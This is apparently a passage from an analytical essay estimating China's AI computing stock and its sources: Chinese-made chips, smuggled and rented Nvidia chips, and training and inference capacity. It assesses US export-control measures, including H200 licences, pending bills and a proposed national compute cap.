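| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth per H100e (TB/s) | China's stock by operations | China's stock by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4.0 | 27 | 0.22 million | 1.8 million |
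| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.50 million | 0.62 million |
| H100 | 3.35 | 3.35 | | |
| B200 | 8.0 | 3.2 | | |

Valuing just the H20s and 910Cs by bandwidth would raise the computing power inside China from 1.8 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and the total including rented chips from 2.8 million to 4.5 million.

The right value for an H20 depends on how many requests it handles at once. When several requests share one reading of the weights, the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. If each weight takes up one byte and $B$ requests share each reading, the two chips can perform at most this many trillion operations per second:

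$$\text{H20: } \min(296,\ 8B) \qquad \text{H100: } \min(1{,}979,\ 6.7B)$$

The H20 is faster up to about 44 requests, and the H100 is faster above that. Beyond about 300 requests, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. This simple model leaves out the stored text of each conversation. A chip has to read that text separately for every request, so long conversations favour the H20.

At equal H100e totals, Huaweiopolis would have more memory bandwidth than Nvidiana. ChinaTalk argues that chips in Huaweiopolis would spend much of their time waiting for memory, but with so many H20s, the opposite is more likely. If all 6.5 million of the country's weaker chips were H20s, their combined bandwidth would be nearly six times that of Nvidiana's top two tiers. The 910C also has more bandwidth per H100e than the B200. Slow memory is still a handicap for each Chinese chip, because a company has to divide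 a large model among more chips to answer a user quickly.

### Connecting many weak chips

The network is a more serious problem for Huang's plan. Chips exchange data much more slowly than they read their own memory. In ChinaTalk's example, eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second from memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second over the network. Every exchange can make chips wait, and a developer with weaker chips needs more chips and therefore more exchanges.

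China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, measured how delays grow with the size of a cluster. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by its Xingchen AGI Lab, describes an attempt to stop background tasks from interrupting the ordinary processors that direct the AI chips. The change raised training speed by 1% to 2% on 512 Ascend chips but by 5% to 10% on 8,192. A late processor holds up every chip waiting for its results, so small interruptions slow a large cluster more.

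Even with only 224 Chinese K100 accelerators, a team training an image model had significant delays from exchanges between servers, according to the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). Measured by operations, those chips are equivalent to only about 45 H100s.

Huang's answer was that "Huawei is a networking company". Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips so they can work like one large machine. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, written for a US House committee, Chan (2026) agrees that such systems perform strongly, though they are less power-efficient than American ones. Systems like CloudMatrix reduce the problem within each group of chips, but a large training run still has to connect many groups.

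ChinaTalk also warns that late updates can stop a model from learning properly. That can happen if chips continue with outdated results, but large training runs normally make every chip wait for the updates, so a slow network mainly makes training take longer.

Immature software makes all this harder. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, tried to run two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend devices and had to make twelve changes to the inference software. One version was so large that Yu had to split it in two ways at once, and an error in how the software passed data between the two halves silently corrupted the output. Device faults also occasionally stopped the service under heavy load.

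DeepSeek itself has had more success. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### What a 910C is worth in training

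One 910C counts as five H20s in H100e, but ChinaTalk wrote in a follow-up that it is slightly worse than an H20 for training. If ChinaTalk valued each 910C like an H20, the 650,000 chips would add 97,000 H100e instead of 499,000, and China's total would fall from 2.84 million to 2.44 million.

That seems too harsh. Huawei has reported using 30% of its chips' theoretical speed in a large training run. At that rate, a 910C would do about 235 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than the H20's theoretical peak of 148 trillion. Breakdowns and restarts would lower the 910C's figure, but an H20 would not reach its peak in practice either.

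Cunningham's model gives a value in between. In the model, one GB300 matches eight to ten 910Cs in training, after allowing for communication delays and failures. If a GB300 is worth 2.3 to 2.5 H100s in training, each 910C is worth 0.23 to 0.31. China's total would then be 300,000 to 350,000 H100e lower. For inference, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia chip replaces only three to five Ascends. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* reports that DeepSeek's researchers were also testing inference when they measured the 910C at 60% of an H100, so their result is weak evidence of how it performs in training.

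### What Chinese laboratories trained in 2026

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Epoch AI judged that defects and the spread of chips across many developers made large training runs on Chinese hardware difficult but not impossible. Several companies have since completed such runs. The H100e figures below are theoretical peaks, calculated with ChinaTalk's conversion rates.

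| Developer and model | Chinese chips | H100e | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | more than 50,000, probably like the 910B | about 17,000 | full training |
| China Telecom, Xing 4 (285 billion parameters) | 8,192 910Cs | about 6,300 | initial training |
| Huawei-led team, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | 1,000 910Cs | about 770 | refinement after initial training |

The delivery company Meituan did not name its chips, but said that they had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore rules out the 910C and the 950 series, which have more, and suggests the 910B or something similar. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six:

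$$6 \times 48 \text{ billion} \times 35 \text{ trillion} \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips would need about 33 days for this. Meituan reported that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, but did not publish the length of the run or the failure rate. In outside tests, LongCat-2.0 scored near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best American models.

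China Telecom designed its model around the 910C, which is strong at large matrix multiplications but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory. The developers chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. They are now training models with more than a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

The third project involved much less work because it refined an already trained model. This step, called post-training, uses far less computing power than initial training, and much of it consists of running the model to generate practice answers. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) cites the Shenzhen government as the source for the 1,000-chip cluster.

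DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for inference but too generous for training. The 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's initial training. DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot AI still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. That may change with DeepSeek's next model, V5, which the company plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

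### One training run or a whole population

A single training run needs only a small part of China's computing power. Take a run of $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government and about ten times the LongCat run. On H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit peak, it would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days}$$

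That is 50,000 H100s for about two months. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model, because researchers also test designs and train smaller versions. The whole project would then occupy at least 40,000 H100s for a year, or about 2% of the computing power inside China.

Chinese chips could do this on a somewhat smaller scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier model, took an estimated $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. Huang is therefore probably right that China can train a model of this size with weaker chips. He gave no figure for Mythos, so it is unclear whether this also holds for that model.

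A single training run would need chips of the same kind in one place. Cunningham points out that chips from different Chinese makers use different software and connections, so a developer cannot simply combine them. The makers' combined total of 904,000 H100e therefore overstates the largest cluster anyone could build from their chips.

Serving users takes far more chips. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. China officially reported 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. At Cunningham's rates, processing that many would take about 470,000 to 730,000 Ascends with Flash, or 1.7 to 2.6 million with Pro. China had about 1.25 million Ascends at the end of 2025. It also uses H20s and other chips to serve users, but better models could easily use up the whole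 stock.

Many companies also compete for these chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can concentrate enough computing power on a few important projects, but its limited total restricts how many companies can compete and how widely they can offer their services. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones and spend much of it on next-generation research. In December 2026, the founder of the Chinese start-up MiniMax gave its new M4 model a score of 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the main reason, according to Chi and Xu.

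Dwarkesh Patel made the same distinction when he interviewed Huang. Patel argued that a million copies of a model that can hack computers are much more dangerous than a thousand, so computing power for inference matters even after China has trained such a model. Huang replied that China already had more than enough computing power for the dangers Patel described, but did not say how many copies it could run.

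### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that China's best models were "several months or more" behind American ones. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months. Ahmed blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

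The lag in chips is much longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Chan attributes the smaller gap in models to more efficient designs, distillation, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Chinese developers also still do much of their work on American chips, which make up about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total. A laboratory with only Chinese chips would probably produce models that are further behind than the best Chinese models are now.

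Comparing published models can also understate the lag, because American companies do not release all their models publicly. When Huang gave the interview, for example, only selected organisations could use Mythos.

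## What does the estimate imply for export controls?

ChinaTalk bases its main policy conclusion on the uncertainty of the figure. Zakaria argues that nobody can judge the export controls properly without a credible number, and that for now any verdict "can only be based on hunches". Remote access is the least certain part of the count, so Zakaria wants the US government to find out how much computing power Chinese companies rent, even if it does not stop them.

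### Identifying cloud customers

ChinaTalk proposes rules for cloud companies similar to the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. It points to a regulation the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. That rule would not cover a Malaysian neocloud that owns its chips, so ChinaTalk also wants the government to make Nvidia disclose who uses the chips in such data centres.

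The US government and Nvidia have each taken partial steps since April. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives data-centre operators a reason to find out which customers have a Chinese parent company. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. But a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it, so the software will probably help more with detecting smuggling than with measuring remote access.

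ChinaTalk acknowledges that customer checks could violate privacy rights and expose cloud companies to excessive liability. A provider would have to give the government confidential business information, and it might face penalties if a customer hid its ownership behind a shell company. Customers who dislike the checks could also move to providers not subject to American law.

Privacy is a stronger objection to enforcing a limit on individual companies than to counting the compute they use. The government could test the estimate of 1,026,000 H100e with only a total from each provider for customers headquartered in China, without their names or any information about what they run. It would need names and owners to enforce a limit, because a company could otherwise split a large order among its subsidiaries.

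### Licences for Nvidia's H200

In January 2026 BIS, the US export-control agency, began reviewing exports of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China case by case. Until then, its default had in effect been to refuse them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants must show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyers have screening procedures, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement also includes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

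Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as somewhat more. If the approved chips were all of these two types, they would add almost half to the 1.8 million H100e of computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China.

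Few of them have arrived. The licensing tables, dated 11 May, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, the typical price of the older H800, that would be about 80,000 chips. Reuters reports that in November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

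China's government is a large part of why the numbers are low. It wants to reduce dependence on American technology and approves H200 imports case by case. Each company's US licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each.

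AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. At $30,000 each, these chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

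Totals for late 2026 that rely on Grunewald's forecast also look too high, because the forecast assumed nearly six times as many legally imported H200s as have been delivered. The chips in Hong Kong could quickly make up the difference if there really are that many and Beijing let them in.

### The bills in Congress

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, but they had not released the final text by 4 December. The table also includes two related bills.

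| Bill | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 | Part of the estimate affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | no Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, with limits on remote access | set to join the defence bill | legal imports, remote access |
| Chip Security Act | location checks or inventories for advanced chips sent abroad | set to join the defence bill | smuggled chips |
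| MATCH Act | limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | set to join the defence bill | Chinese-made chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | power for BIS to license remote access | passed the House, sent to the Senate Banking Committee | remote access |
| SCALE Act | exports of chips up to 110% of the performance of China's best | introduced in spring 2026 | legal imports |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access itself and penalise violations, but only if the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains.

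Senator Dave McCormick (2025) supported the Senate version, arguing that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign users train models on American chips remotely. The November rule controls physical exports, so it gives BIS little direct power over chips that are already abroad or never leave the United States. The AI Overwatch Act also contains remote-access language that McCormick supports, so Congress could close this gap without a separate vote on the Remote Access Security Act.

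In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The strictest tracking option would require a chip to respond to a signal that helps establish its location.

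Milder options may achieve much less. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back for the visit. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. If Congress passes it in December 2026, hundreds of thousands of chips could still leave without that mechanism during 2027, and the law would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

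### Why a cap on China's total would be hard to administer

In a December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, suggested limiting China's total AI computing power to 10% of American capacity. A limit on each chip's performance would allow China to buy any number of slightly weaker chips, which the letter called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", according to ChinaTalk.

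To apply the cap, BIS would first have to know how large it is. Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million H100e sold worldwide and a 72% American share give a cap of

$$0.10 \times 0.72 \times 20 \text{ million} \approx 1.4 \text{ million H100e}$$

The 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China are already above this limit. But the range around that figure, about 1.4 to 2.7 million, corresponds to 10% to 19% of American capacity, so BIS could not be sure whether China was just at the limit or at nearly twice that level.

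The answer also depends on whether rented chips are counted by location or by user. For late 2026, Pilz and Khan estimate China's compute at about 9% of the American total by location and about 12% by user. Even if both estimates were exact, China would be below the cap when chips are counted by location but above it when they are counted by user.

To decide how many chips it could still license, BIS would then have to subtract everything China already has from the cap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a range almost as wide as the cap itself. If American capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as world capacity recently has, the 10% cap would also rise from 1.4 million to about 2.3 million H100e in six months, so a count that took that long to compile would be badly out of date.

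Moolenaar's letter also takes memory and network speed into account, which is sensible but makes the total even harder to calculate. BIS would have to choose how much weight to give each measure. Because China has many H20s, that choice could affect the total more than several hundred thousand smuggled chips would.

Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chip China can make at scale, a limit that doesn't depend on the national total. ChinaTalk prefers this limit because it concentrates on the quality of individual chips and is easier to observe, since engineers can test a Huawei chip but nobody can inspect every data centre in China.

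Even so, BIS would need to decide which Chinese chip to base the limit on. The Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 H100s, so a limit based on it would be about 0.85 H100e, which would exclude the H200. But the 910C relies on foreign parts. If it doesn't count as a chip China can make itself, a limit based on the newer Ascend 950, at about 0.5 H100e, would be about 0.55.

The choice of measure could reverse the result for the H20. It is far below either limit when measured by operations, but its memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second is more than 110% of the 910C's 3.2. The bill would also bring back the problem the original proposal was meant to solve, since a million chips at 0.85 H100e each would add almost half as much computing power as China already has at home.

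### Are the controls working?

Supporters of the controls consider them to be working if the United States stays well ahead, even though China still gets some chips. ChinaTalk's estimate supports their case, because it puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at only about a seventh, including the chips it rents. The controls also more than doubled the price of legally imported computing power.

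The absolute size of the total counts against this view. Developing one large model would occupy only about 2% of the computing power inside China, and the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The controls also don't fully explain the American lead, since American technology companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do.

Critics in both parties think Chinese developers are getting around the controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott complained that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him do so. Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia's chips were being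 smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's total, or 49% if Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling and King's lower figure for rentals replace ChinaTalk's numbers. However, these are the two weakest parts of the count. Smuggled chips alone are only 16% of the total, and most renting was legal until November 2026, so better enforcement of the old rules would have removed much less computing power than the 52% suggests.

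A rough comparison with a world without controls shows how both sides could be partly right. Chinese customers accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales when they could still buy the A800 and H800. Nineteen per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide would be 3.8 million. Leaving out the 5 million that Google owns, much of it in chips of its own design, lowers this to about 2.9 million. ChinaTalk counted only 1.9 million H100e of American-designed chips that China can use:

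| American-designed chips available to China | H100e |
|---|---|
| Without controls, at 19% of sales | 2.9 to 3.8 million |
| Legal imports only | 0.46 million |
| Legal imports and smuggled chips | 0.91 million |
| Legal imports, smuggled and rented chips | 1.94 million |

On these figures, the controls reduced China's access to American chips by a third to a half. Without smuggling and renting, the reduction would have been more than 80%. The weak point is the assumption that China's share would have stayed at 19% without the controls, because Chinese companies might not have kept pace with the enormous growth in American spending. If their share would have fallen to 10% to 13% anyway, the controls had almost no effect on the total computing power available to them, though they still pushed much of it out of China.

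Others consider the controls self-defeating because they push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips and cost American companies sales. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill to restrict chip exports, and Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, still maintains that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". He also wants the United States to get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. China's embassy in Washington objects more broadly, warning that the bills in Congress would damage global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

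Chinese-made chips are the best evidence for this view in ChinaTalk's count. They supply half of the computing power inside China, and Huawei alone may make almost as much again in 2026. Chinese companies have also begun to train large models on them, so Huawei has customers who report faults and help improve its software.

But many of these chips contain foreign parts, so they are weak evidence of how far the controls have advanced Chinese manufacturing. American-designed chips still provide about two-thirds of the computing power that China can use. Nvidia gets paid for most of the chips that smugglers divert and neoclouds rent out, so the controls have moved part of its Chinese business to other countries.

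The lost sales are also small compared with Nvidia's total. BIS approved 879,000 chips, including some from AMD, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

Washington approved hundreds of thousands of H200 chips for export to China, and Beijing blocked most of them. This is the closest thing to a test of relaxing the controls, and it suggests that lifting them would not restore Nvidia's sales or stop China from promoting Huawei. Opponents can reply that the controls are why Beijing learned not to depend on American suppliers. Both may be true, because even if the controls helped to start China's drive for its own chips, lifting them would not necessarily end it.
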